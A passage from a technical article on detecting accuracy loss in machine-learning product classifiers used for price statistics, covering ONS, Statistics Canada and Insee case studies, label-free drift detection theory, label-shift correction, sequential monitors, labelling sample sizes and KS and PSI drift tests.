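The model was a set of gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. ONS trained it on three of the six months and tested it on the other three. Averaged over the 85 categories, precision (the share of products the model assigns to a category that belong there) was 0.79, and recall (the share of a category's true members that the model finds) was 0.76. Precision was 0.96 for women's jeans but only 0.53 for women's suit jackets. The test data contained 50 suit jackets among about 21,700 products, so a few errors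 change that score noticeably.

Testing on different months comes close to testing for drift. However, ONS did not say which months came first, and the published scores include no comparison with unseen products from the training months, so the 0.79 cannot show how much accuracy the model lost on products from another part of the year, or whether the loss grew with time.

### Leaving the doubtful cases out

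By 2023 ONS had 133 clothing categories and a better model. The model gives each product a probability for its chosen category, and ONS was considering a confidence threshold below which the model would make no prediction. The 2023 paper reports the effect of this threshold.

| Minimum confidence | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
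| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

In a category with these average scores, the model without a threshold finds 840 of 1,000 dresses, and 14% of the items it labels as dresses are something else. With a threshold of 0.75, it finds 660, and that share falls to 8%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 loses another 50 dresses with no visible gain in precision.

The panel supported leaving out some genuine products to avoid including wrong ones. According to the minutes in the UK Statistics Authority's *Advisory Panels on Consumer Prices* (2023), one member argued that adding a genuine item to a category does little good compared with the harm from adding a wrong one. Another said that leaving out unclassifiable products loses no information as long as their prices move in the same way as those of the rest.

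That condition may well fail for clothing. Garments usually start at a high price and end in a clearance sale, and Greenhough found that the price of individual products fell by an average of 3% a month. If the model is least confident about new styles, the threshold removes the newest garments and keeps those heading for clearance. The index would then fall too fast, while precision would still look excellent. A rise in the share of products without a prediction could be an early sign of this, provided that the model's confidence drops on unfamiliar products.

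One member asked what the minimum acceptable score should be, and the minutes record no answer. In October 2023 ONS still called the clothing work experimental and had set no date for using it in the official index.

### Accuracy on products that arrive later

Goussev and Spackman (2021) of Statistics Canada ran a clearer test of a frozen model in *Machine Learning Classifier Evaluation Criteria*, though they used liquor sales records instead of scraped clothing pages. The public data, from the US state of Iowa, contain 3,208 products for 2019 and 941 new ones for 2020. They sorted the products into 14 categories, such as bourbon or flavoured vodka.

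They trained five kinds of model on 80% of the 2019 products and tested them on the other 20%, chosen at random. The best model scored 0.89. They then refitted it on all the 2019 products and applied it, without further retraining, to the new products of each quarter of 2020. It scored 0.82, 0.83, 0.81 and 0.82.

The score is an average of six F1-scores. Three treat all errors alike, and the other three give partial credit for near misses. For example, classifying an unflavoured vodka as flavoured vodka earns two thirds of the credit, while classifying it as a liqueur earns none. The three scores without partial credit fell further, from 0.86–0.88 in 2019 to 0.70–0.81 in 2020.

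The score dropped in the first quarter and then stayed level, whereas gradual ageing would have lowered it steadily. More likely, the 2019 test was too easy. A random split puts similar products, such as two bottle sizes of the same whisky, in both the training and test data, while a truly new product often has no close match in the training data. The state's own product categories supplied most of the labels in both years, so a change of labellers probably played little part. But about 235 new products a quarter, spread over 14 categories, are too few to detect a slow decline of a point or two.

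A team that classifies scraped products should probably measure its model's starting accuracy on products that appeared after the training data was collected. Otherwise, it may mistake the first month's drop in accuracy for drift.

A much larger gap appears in till data from French discount shops. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026), a review of work by statistical offices, cites a 2024 study by Montbroussous and Monziols. Their model classified 97.4% of its labelled test data correctly. On unlabelled data from hard-discount stores, it assigned the right category to products that made up only 41.4% of spending. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the second is weighted by spending and a few best-selling products in the wrong category can pull it down. The data also came from a different kind of shop, so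 the fall shows what can happen when a company adds a new retailer without updating its model, rather than the effect of time alone.

Scores on artificial data are even less informative. In Beskorovainyi's benchmark of synthetic product names, the best model reached an F1-score of 0.997. When he regenerated the names without simulated typing errors, all seven models scored 1.

### From a wrong category to a wrong inflation figure

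Statistical offices can judge errors by their effect on a published number. A stable error rate can cancel out of a price index, but a drifting one shows up as inflation or deflation. Suppose an office tracks the average price of women's dresses. Dresses cost 40 pounds on average, and the tops that the model wrongly includes cost 20. If tops make up 5% of the category in both March and April, the average is 39 pounds in both months, and the error does not affect the inflation figure. If shops word their April titles differently and the share of tops rises to 15%, the average falls to 37 pounds, and the office reports a 5% drop in prices although no shop has changed its prices.

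An office could avoid this by following individual products instead of averages, but that method works poorly when products are replaced often. Greenhough used it for women's dresses, and his index fell by 20% in seven months because it included each garment's price cuts towards clearance but not the higher price of its replacement. When he tracked the average price of groups of similar garments, the index fell by about 13%, and he could not say whether even that was realistic. Fast-changing catalogues push offices towards averages, which are sensitive to which products the model puts into them.

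How much a classification error matters depends on which products the model confuses. An abstract for the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, held by Germany's statistical office, Destatis, illustrates this with apples. In its example, a pear filed as an apple hardly changes the average price of apples, unlike an iPhone filed as an apple. Standard classifiers pick the most probable category, which minimises the number of errors. The abstract proposes minimising their severity instead, using a table of how much each confusion distorts the price index.

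ONS tried to measure the effect on real clothing by sorting the same scraped data with five algorithms and comparing the resulting indices for each of four kinds of women's clothing. Comparing a model's index with one built on correct categories would have been better, but ONS had no long series of consecutive labelled months.

For dresses and jeans, which the models sort well, four of the five indices stayed close together. The fifth, from a single decision tree with an average F1-score of only 0.42, diverged. The indices for sports bottoms moved together reasonably well despite an F1-score of just 0.63. Those for suit jackets, which had a score of 0.55 and few products, spread apart. A low score therefore distorts an index more when the category is small.

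Greenhough points out that this method can miss errors that all the good algorithms share. If they all file denim dresses under jeans, their indices agree with each other but are all wrong whenever the price of denim moves. Drift can be missed in the same way. Five models trained on the same old labels will probably misclassify the same new products, so their agreement is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

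Goussev's *Identifying and mitigating misclassification* describes clothing data scraped from three Canadian retailers between June 2018 and December 2021. Statistics Canada had used the data in its price index, and staff had checked all the categories. With correct categories for 43 months, researchers can compute the true index and measure how classification errors change it. Goussev planned three experiments. The first adds random errors at different rates and recomputes the index. The second uses outlier detection to flag some of a classifier's output and counts how many real errors it catches. The third simulates the whole monthly routine, in which a model sorts the new products, staff correct the flagged ones, and the corrections are added to the training data.

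His abstract for a July 2023 congress describes the design but gives no results, so it doesn't show how far errors moved the index or which check caught the most. The first experiment would also leave open whether random errors affect the index as real ones do, because they differ in two ways that have opposite effects on the index. Random errors mix unrelated products, which disturbs an average price more than confusing two similar jackets does. But they occur at the same rate every month, while drift adds errors suddenly and to one kind of product.

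### A nine-point gap in France

Since the end of 2022, France's national statistics institute, Insee, has used a model to assign one of 732 activity codes to companies when they register, based on their own descriptions of their business. These descriptions aren't scraped, but their source changed when a new registration system replaced the old one. In *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model*, Faria, Randriamanana and Seimandi report an accuracy of 89% on data from the old system and 80% on a small set of newer cases from its replacement.

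The slides for Insee's talk *Retraining strategies for an economic activity classification model* (2024) attribute the drop to a distribution shift, and descriptions in the new system were indeed longer on average. But the new test set was also unrepresentative, because only certain types of company used the new system at first. The labeling had changed too. Some of the old data's reference labels came from Sicore, an earlier rule-based program, and people coded only what Sicore could not, whereas they coded everything in the new test set.

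The change of labels could account for much of the gap. The paper does not give the real shares, but an example with invented ones shows how. Suppose that Sicore coded half of the old test cases, and that the model, having learned from Sicore's output, reproduces its codes 98% of the time. If the model agrees with the human coders on 80% of the other half, it scores 89%. Now suppose that people recode the Sicore half and that the model agrees with them on 88% of it, because people and rules sometimes read a description differently. The score drops to 84%, although the model and the descriptions have not changed.

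Faria and colleagues retrained the model on new data combined with old data going back to various years, and every version scored between 77% and 78%. If the new style of description had caused the whole drop, retraining on data from the new system should have repaired it. These scores are not directly comparable with the 80%, because they were measured on a larger set of about 8,400 hand-coded cases. The new data may also have been poor for training. The registry accepts the model's own code whenever the model is confident, so part of any new training set repeats the old model's decisions, including its mistakes.

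On part of the hand-coded set, Insee's simple model scored 75% and CamemBERT, a larger French language model, scored 76%. In 17% of cases, the two models gave the same code but the annotator gave a different one. When the researchers looked at these cases, it was often unclear that the annotator was right. If the annotator was wrong in half of them, the simple model's accuracy would be about 83%. Only one person had coded each description, and the researchers recommend adding a second coder and an arbiter to settle disagreements.

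Real drift therefore explains some of the nine points, but the published numbers are not enough to work out how many. To find out, today's annotators could recode 1,000 descriptions from the old system, which would take about 17 hours at Insee's pace of about a minute each. The difference between the model's scores on these descriptions with the old and new labels would be the effect of the labels. The rest of the gap would come from the changed text and the changed mix of companies.

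### How Insee watches the model

Every night a program collects the log of previous requests and rebuilds a dashboard. Staff can see how many descriptions arrived, what share the model coded automatically, and the model's confidence. They can also pick two periods and compare how often the model predicted each code, or look at the length of the descriptions and the most frequent words. This last view would reveal changes such as the new system's longer texts.

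Because the dashboard alone cannot show whether the codes are right, Insee draws cases from the registry for annotators to code by hand. The early batches were random samples from January 2022 to February 2023, and later ones come from the most recent dates. The dashboard uses the hand-coded cases to calculate a monthly accuracy with a margin of error.

The confidence score also determines whether the model or a person assigns the code. The program subtracts the probability of the second most likely code from that of the most likely. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the program keeps the model's code. Otherwise a person chooses, with the model's five best guesses on the screen. Faria and colleagues expect a new kind of business to get a low confidence score, so that a person codes it and that code becomes training data. This works only if the model's confidence is low for things absent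 from its training data. In the invented catalogue, "walking" may have appeared in the training titles only in "walking boots". The model could then classify a walking pad as footwear with high confidence, and no person would see it.

The slides propose retraining twice a year, on the grounds that the shifts in Insee's data are not large. The paper suggests every three to six months and leaves the final strategy open. A fall in monthly accuracy, an unusual shift in the incoming data, a change in the meaning of a code or repeated complaints from companies could trigger extra retraining. Companies complain about wrong codes because they care how the state classifies them. Scraped catalogues lack this kind of evidence, since a shop has no reason to find out how an outside model has classified its products.

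### Labels over many months

Measuring how fast a product classifier loses accuracy would require freezing a model and scoring it every month on new random samples of products, labelled under the same rules throughout. ONS had labels for six separate months, and the Iowa test covered four quarters. Goussev's 43 months of checked Canadian clothing data come closest, but they cover only three retailers, and he proposed using them to study how errors affect the index, not how a frozen model's accuracy declines.

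Such series are rare partly because labelling takes time. At a minute per case, Insee's 8,400 labels would take about 140 hours, and the invented company could label 500 offers a month in just over a working day. Keeping the rules constant is harder. ONS went from 85 clothing categories to 133 in about three years, and the new European product classification that took effect in January 2026 changed where smart watches belong. An office that wants an unbroken series has to code each sampled product under both the old list and the new one for as long as it wants to compare the two periods.

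## What can be proved about detecting errors without correct answers

At Insee's pace of a minute per label, one person would need about a month of full-time work to check one day's 10,000 offers. So on most days the invented company has 10,000 inputs and their predictions, but no correct answers. Mathematical proofs show that some errors cannot be detected from such data, and that others can be calculated if the change is of a known type.

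### When only the right answers change

Take any monitor that reads a day's offers and either raises an alarm or stays quiet. It may also read the model's predictions and confidence scores, but the frozen model computes those from the offers, so they contain nothing new about the world. For every possible batch of offers, the monitor's rule determines whether the alarm goes off. The chance of an alarm is the total probability of the batches that set it off:

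P(alarm) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ), over all batches that trigger the alarm

This sum doesn't include the correct answers, so if P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the chance of an alarm doesn't change. A monitor tuned to go off on 1% of ordinary days will also go off on 1% of the days after the change.

Suppose the new category list in change D reassigns more than smart rings. It moves 8% of all offers, or 800 of the 10,000 a day, and the model used to sort all 800 correctly. The model still returns the same categories for the same offers, so its correct predictions fall from 9,200 to 8,400 a day and its accuracy from 92% to 84%. The titles, prices, predictions and confidence scores look exactly as they did before.

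Without labels, a monitor can detect only drift that also changes the distribution of the inputs. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits this limit to a 2010 paper by Žliobaitė, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) still takes it as its starting point. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) quantifies it. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any one set of batches. An alarm can then be at most δ more likely on a bad day than on a good one. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad days with an alarm and the share of good days without one, is therefore at most (1 + δ)/2. If the input distribution doesn't change, δ is 0 and no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 1/2, which is what random guessing achieves.

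Because δ refers to a whole batch, small changes in the inputs add up. If one offer in 1,000 is now a walking pad (change A), the chance that a day's 10,000 offers include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. A monitor checking for walking pads would almost always detect the change, but that would not show whether the model sorts them correctly.

Sanderink tested the bound on images, using a second model that predicts how wrong the first will be on each input. The test measured AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a good one. Averaging the predicted errors over 10,000 corrupted images gave an AUROC of 0.955. When Sanderink kept the images and changed only their labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, as it had to be. On a model that ranks stocks, such averages reached about 0.55 at picking out bad days, against 0.72 for a monitor that used the model's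 realised results. The stock comparison used simulated trading in at most 100 stocks and a ranking model that had missed its own quality threshold, so it shows little beyond this one case.

The limit also matters for retraining. Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, retrained models only when the distribution of their inputs had moved. On synthetic data, stock-market data and Wikipedia page views, the average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most, stayed within 0.01 of the loss from retraining at every step. On heartbeat recordings it was 0.32, compared with 0.13 for retraining at every step. Shikhman attributes this gap to differences between patients in how normal and abnormal beats look, which don't show up in the overall distribution of inputs.

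### Large changes that do no harm

Data can also change without affecting accuracy. Suppose the shop that supplies 2,000 of the offers adds "free delivery" to every title. All of these titles are new, so any comparison with the reference window, the past batch used as the baseline, will flag the shop. But if the model gives those two words no weight, it returns the same categories as before and its accuracy doesn't change.

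Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, illustrate this with two classes that form round clouds of points. When the centres are four standard deviations apart, a dividing line halfway between them misclassifies 2.3% of either class. The error therefore stays at 2.3% even if one class shrinks from 70% of cases to 30%, which is a large change in the inputs. When the centres are only two standard deviations apart, their formula gives an error of about 13% for the model that is best when one class makes up a quarter of cases. If that class grows to three quarters, the same model's error doubles to 26%, and if it shrinks to a tenth, the error falls to 9%.

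The size of a change in the data is also a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join that empties a whole group of columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in one other column can do serious harm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests on handwritten digits, shifting the image slightly consistently harmed the model, although a person would hardly find the digit harder to read.

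Even a change in the right answers can be harmless. If the model had always filed smart rings under watches, it would be wrong about them both before and after their correct category changed from jewellery to electronics. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey, calls the connection between a model's loss and this sort of drift "rather vague" and advises against relying on loss to detect drift. But the company mostly wants to know about harmful drift, which raises the error by more than a set tolerance, and to detect that it has to estimate the error.

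### Two explanations for the same inputs

Suppose we know perfectly the distribution of the old labeled data and of the new unlabeled inputs. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that we can then work out any classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if our assumptions about the drift allow just one possible P(Y|X) for that data. Without such assumptions, no method works for every kind of drift.

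The "Band, black" offers from the Christmas example show why. Between October and December, the title's share of all offers rises from 0.5% to 0.8%. If this is because electronics grew (label shift), the proportion of these offers that are jewellery falls from 80% to 50%. If shops are using the title more often and its meaning hasn't changed (covariate shift), the proportion stays at 80%. Both explanations fit the December titles perfectly, so it is impossible to tell from the titles whether a model that answers "jewellery" is right 50% or 80% of the time.

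More unlabelled data doesn't help. Ten million unlabelled offers would determine P(X) almost exactly but wouldn't show which of the possible labelings is correct. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for models that return a set of candidate categories. Assumptions such as covariate shift or label shift help because they rule out most of the possible labelings before anyone looks at the new data.

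### Working back to the true shares

Label shift buys the most, because it allows an exact calculation. Suppose a model sorts garments into shirts and dresses, and on old labelled data it recognised 90% of shirts and 80% of dresses. If p is the share of shirts, the share of offers it calls "shirt" is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Suppose a model sorts offers into shirts and dresses, recognising 90% of shirts and 80% of dresses. If a share p of offers are shirts, the model calls 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p of all offers shirts. With equal numbers of shirts and dresses, that is 55%. One month the model calls 69% of offers shirts. If shirts and dresses still look as they did, the recognition rates still hold, so p = (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.70, up from 0.50. The model's expected accuracy, estimated without new labels, is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 87%, up from 85%.

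Lipton, Wang and Smola prove in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that this works for any number of categories, using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true category. The proof assumes that each category looks the same as before, that every category in the new data occurred in the old, and that the matrix is invertible, which it is not if the model cannot tell two categories apart. Under these conditions, the true shares have changed if, and only if, the predicted shares have, so a drift test on the column of predictions is enough.

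The calculation above divides by 0.7, the sum of the two recognition rates minus 1. This magnifies errors more when the model is weak. If the model recognised only 55% of each class, the calculation would divide by 0.1, and a one-point error in the predicted share would become a ten-point error in the estimated true share. Recognition rates are also hard to measure for rare categories. ONS had 50 suit jackets in its test data, so the margin of error on their recognition rate is well over ten points either way.

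In *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2020), a study from Statistics Netherlands, Meertens, Diks and colleagues compare this correction with a popular alternative. For each predicted label, the alternative takes the share of offers that really were shirts in the old test data and applies it to the new predictions. In the garment example it gives 0.69 × 0.818 + 0.31 × 0.111, or 60% shirts instead of 70%. Labelling more old data doesn't reduce this error, because those data have the old mix. The correction, which divides by the recognition rates, has almost no such bias but is noisier. By the paper's formula, 500 labelled test cases give its 70% estimate a standard error of about two percentage points. When the mix hasn't changed, the alternative is always more accurate, so the choice depends on how much drift the office expects and how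 large its test set is.

Later work refines the method but keeps the same assumption. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) derives estimates that use the data more efficiently, and *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) presents a way to detect when the class shares change as data arrive.

Meertens and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable where the class causes the data, as when a roof with solar panels produces a certain aerial photograph. Change B, the switch to cents, breaks it. Suppose the affected shop supplies a fifth of all garments, and half of its garments are shirts. The model has learned that dresses cost more, so with prices in cents it labels everything from this shop a dress. The share of garments it labels as shirts falls from 55% to 44%. From this, the correction estimates that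 34% of garments are shirts and that accuracy is 83%. Shirts are actually still half of all garments, and accuracy has fallen to 78%.

Doing the calculation separately for each shop reveals the fault, which the overall figure doesn't show because any share between 0.2 and 0.9 corresponds to some possible mix. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that the error rate can be calculated in this way when the class shares change differently in each group, and a group could be a shop. For the shop with prices in cents, a predicted share of 0% implies that −29% of its garments are shirts. An impossible answer like this proves that garments there no longer look as they did, or at least that the old recognition rates don't apply.

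### Estimates from the model's confidence

Garg and colleagues propose a method, Average Thresholded Confidence, that estimates accuracy without requiring anyone to name the type of drift. Suppose the model is right on 92% of old labelled offers. An engineer finds the confidence level below which 8% of those offers fall. If 12% of today's offers fall below the same level, the estimated accuracy is 88%.

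In the paper's tests, the method was usually several times more accurate than earlier methods. For a model that rates Amazon reviews, its estimate was off by 1.6 points on average. Its errors were larger when the broad classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of thing, as happens when a catalogue's products are replaced. On four image collections that changed this way, its estimates were off by 7, 11, 11 and 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 points when the same collections changed in other ways.

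A theorem by the same researchers implies that the method must fail in some cases. After change D, the confidence scores are the same as before, so the estimate stays at 92% while the true accuracy is 84%. If the model confidently classifies a walking pad as footwear, the method also counts that prediction as correct.

Other methods estimate the error rate from disagreement between models. One trains a second model on the same data with different random settings and uses the share of offers on which the two differ as its estimate. In Garg and colleagues' comparison, this estimate was off by 18 points on the Amazon reviews. Models can agree because they make the same mistakes, as with ONS's five algorithms. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses a more elaborate form of disagreement and proves, "under certain assumptions", that its monitor seldom flags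 harmless drift and reliably flags harmful drift. It also reports that the detection rate varies more from run to run than with other methods, so the monitor needs more tuning beforehand.

### Alarms with a guarantee

Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that true labels arrive for at least some cases, possibly late. From old labelled data they calculate an upper limit for the model's old error. As new labels come in, they keep updating a lower limit for the average error since monitoring began. The alarm goes off when

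lower limit of the new error > upper limit of the old error + tolerance

An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable here because it allows for only one look at the data. If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate and the company runs it on fresh data every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or 97%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use limits that hold at all times simultaneously, and they prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen value, such as 5%, however long the monitor runs and whatever form the drift takes. The proof requires a bounded error measure, such as the share of wrong answers, and independent cases. A company can make the cases independent by drawing a fresh random sample of offers every day, even though the same ring stays on sale for weeks.

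The monitor reacts slowly because it averages over its whole history. Suppose the error is 8% for 200 days and then jumps to 16%, and the tolerance is five points. The average since the start doesn't pass 13% until 334 days after the jump. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point, which catches sudden changes sooner. This guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, but no longer guarantees that a false alarm will probably never occur. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a detector for such changes and shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger increases in error.

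Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt the test to cases where no new labels arrive. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors and use old labelled data to find a cut-off that separates likely errors from the rest. The monitor then tracks the share of new cases above the cut-off. The false-alarm guarantee still holds if cases that the second model flags although the first was right don't become more common than in the old data. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings, but they don't claim that it always holds.

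This guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never goes off would also satisfy it. Change D doesn't alter the flagged share, so the test misses it. On US census data from different states and years, the test caught 48% of the harmful changes, and 2% of its alarms were false. The test also assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful for a catalogue. If 1% of offers change each day, a month's 300,000 rows contain only about 13,000 different offers, and a monitor that counts every row as new evidence will greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

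In reply, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that such assumptions are hard to check, and they bring back a few true labels. Another model, for instance a large language model, labels the many unlabelled cases, and the true labels correct its bias:

estimated error = error against machine labels (unlabelled cases) + [true error − error against machine labels] (labelled cases)

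Suppose the deployed model disagrees with the language model on 12% of 9,900 unlabelled offers. On 100 offers that people have labelled, it disagrees with the people on 15% and with the language model on 11%. The estimated error rate is 12 + (15 − 11) = 16%. This estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are bad, though it is more precise when they are good. The human labels also correct for errors that arise because the language model still uses the old category list.

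The false-alarm guarantee is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's and needs no assumption about the machine labels, only a steady supply of true ones. The new monitor is modestly faster than one that uses true labels alone. In a test with increasingly noisy images, one true label and 15 machine labels per step, the error passed the tolerance at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and the one with true labels alone at about 800. A monitor without any true labels, different from Amoukou and colleagues', never raised the alarm. When a language model answered increasingly hard questions, the first two monitors raised the alarm about 220 and 250 steps, respectively, after the error passed the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm, and a lower one would have meant longer delays for all the monitors.

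### How many labels it takes to see a fall

Without a guarantee that holds at all times, the calculation is a standard one. The company draws a random sample of n recent offers, people label them, and it compares the model's accuracy on them with the accuracy it had before. Let p₀ be the old accuracy and p₁ the lower one it wants to notice. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of missing the fall at 10%, it needs about

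n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Detecting the fall in accuracy from 92% to 84%, caused by the 800 wrong predictions, requires (0.446 + 0.470)² / 0.0064, or about 130, labelled offers. Labelling them takes a little over two hours, and no input monitor can detect these errors.

| Accuracy falls from 92% to | Labelled offers needed | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
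| 84% | 130 | 2 hours |
| 87% | 310 | 5 hours |
| 90% | 1,730 | 29 hours |
| 91% | 6,600 | 110 hours |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many labelled offers. These figures apply only if the old accuracy is known exactly. If the company has to measure it too, it needs about 280 labelled offers from each period to detect the fall to 84%.

Monitors with a permanent guarantee need more labels, and the number depends heavily on the tolerance, which is the rise in error they allow before raising an alarm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the tolerance was five points, and 1,000 old labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 points on the old error. With the same settings and an old error of 8%, the lower limit on the new error has to pass 15.5% to raise an alarm. If the true error is now 16%, bringing the lower limit that close to it takes well over 10,000 labels.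 The company should set the tolerance well below the rise in error it wants to detect.

A random sample is also a poor way to find errors in a small part of the catalogue. If the new list moves only smart rings, which make up 20 of the 10,000 offers, overall accuracy falls by 0.2 points, and detecting that would take about 160,000 labels. Someone who has read the new list can label those 20 rings in 20 minutes and find that the model got nearly all of them wrong.

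## How the checks and drift tests work

Labels show a model's errors most clearly, but people need hours to produce them, so automatic checks come first. These test whether a batch has arrived and is new, then whether each field follows its rules and whether the batch resembles earlier ones. The last check measures the error rate on the offers that people have labelled. The table lists which of the four changes in the invented catalogue each check can detect.

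| Check | A, walking pads | B, prices in cents | C, cached pages | D, smart rings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and freshness | No | No | If it counts new offers | No |
| Data validation | If it lists unknown phrases | Yes, on the raw text | No | No |
| Drift test on inputs | Once about 2% of offers are new | Yes | No | No |
| Drift test on predictions | Only if the new offers are numerous | If categories depend on price | No | No |
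| Drift test on learned representations | Only if the new offers are numerous | If they include the price | No | No |
| Error rate on labelled samples | Only if the new offers are numerous | If accuracy falls | Only if labellers open the live page | Yes, if enough offers move |

### Arrival and freshness

The simplest check compares the row count with its usual value, and the newest date in the table with today's. Even well-run feeds have gaps. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) followed three sales-forecasting models in March 2022, and two of the three data sets were missing a day of data within little more than a week. Rows have to be counted separately for each shop, because losing a shop with 200 offers can lower the total by only 2%.

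Change C passes both comparisons, because all 10,000 rows arrive with today's date. Web servers often report the age of a cached copy, and the scraper can save that figure, but not every cache sends it.

Counting what has changed since yesterday is safer. If 1% of products are replaced each day, about 100 of the 10,000 offers should be new, give or take ten, so a day with none means the copy is stuck. A single shop with 200 offers has a 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of showing no new product on a given day, which is too high to justify an alarm. If 2% of prices also change each day, the chance of seeing neither a new product nor a new price is (0.99 × 0.98)²⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. Two such days in a row almost prove a fault, unless the shop updates its catalogue only once a week.

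### Data validation

Data validation checks data against a schema, which lists each expected field with its type, range, permitted values and the share of values that may be missing. A program counts the rows that break each rule and raises an alarm when the count passes a limit. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* notes that tools such as Google's TensorFlow Data Validation can draft the schema from past data. Staff then correct the draft.

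A limit on missing values can be based on their usual rate. If 1% of one shop's 2,000 offers normally lack a price, chance alone moves that share by about 0.22 percentage points from batch to batch. Setting the limit three times that amount above the usual rate gives 1.67%, or 33 offers. If a redesign means the scraper's address no longer matches anything on the page, all 2,000 prices come back empty and exceed the limit immediately.

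Change B is harder to catch, because 24900 is a valid number. A ceiling of 10,000 euros stops the ring but lets through the phone case that went from 24.99 to 2499, because it catches only products that really cost more than 100 euros. Two other rules work better. One checks the raw text for a decimal point followed by two digits, and it has to run before the import turns "249.00" into a number and discards the format. The other divides each price by the same product's price yesterday. If the ratio is exactly 100 for nearly all of a shop's offers, the unit has changed, and the engineer can repair the data by dividing the new prices by 100.

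New category values are the usual sign of change A. If a shop adds a category called "Walking pads", the shop category field will contain a value that is not on the list, but if the shop files them under "Treadmills", the field passes. A rule for titles can list every two-word phrase that is absent from the training titles and now occurs in at least five offers. That would include "walking pad" but also many harmless brand and model names, so somebody has to read the results.

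Change D breaks no rule about the offers, and "jewellery" and "electronics" are both still valid categories. But the company wrote the new list itself, so it can store the list's version with each model and raise an alarm when the current version differs.

### Two ways to compare a batch with an earlier one

Validation rules test rows or simple counts. A drift test compares the whole distribution of a field with its distribution in the reference window. Suppose the reference window and today's batch each contain 10,000 offers. In the reference window, 50% of offers cost up to 50 euros, 30% cost between 50 and 200, and 20% cost more. In today's batch, the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%.

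The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses cumulative shares. For every price x it takes F(x), the share of offers that cost x or less, and finds the largest gap between the two batches:

D = max |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Up to 50 euros the cumulative share has fallen from 50% to 30%, and up to 200 euros from 80% to 60%, so D is 0.20, or more if the gap is wider somewhere inside a band. For two batches of n and m independent offers from the same distribution, D exceeds the following limit only 5% of the time:

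limit = 1.358 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

With 10,000 offers in each batch, this is 0.019. The observed gap is more than ten times as large.

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares p of the reference window with the new shares q, band by band:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p)

The cheapest band contributes (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.6) = 0.102, the middle band contributes nothing, and the most expensive band contributes (0.40 − 0.20) × ln(2) = 0.139, for a total PSI of 0.24. By the most common rule, a PSI below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model. Here a fifth of the catalogue has changed band, but the PSI is still just below the level at which many systems would retrain.

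With the same price bands, change B moves almost all of the affected shop's 2,000 offers into the most expensive band, because anything that costs more than two euros now appears to cost more than 200. If that shop had the same mix as the rest before the change, the overall shares become 40%, 24% and 36%, with a KS gap of 0.16 and a PSI of 0.13. Testing each shop separately gives a KS gap of 0.80 for this one, so the engineer knows where to look.

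Change A takes much longer to detect. If a share s of the offers is new and the rest keep their distribution, the cumulative curves can differ by at most s, apart from chance. A few dozen walking pads therefore cannot push D over 0.019. That takes about 190 walking pads, even if they all have unusual prices.

Neither measure can separate a fault in the scraped copy from a change in the shops, and nor can Lerman and colleagues' comparison of scraped values. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from lending, where the index is most common. A new lender checks every customer's record for marketing purposes, which adds one credit enquiry to each record and makes every customer look riskier, although their actual risk has not changed.

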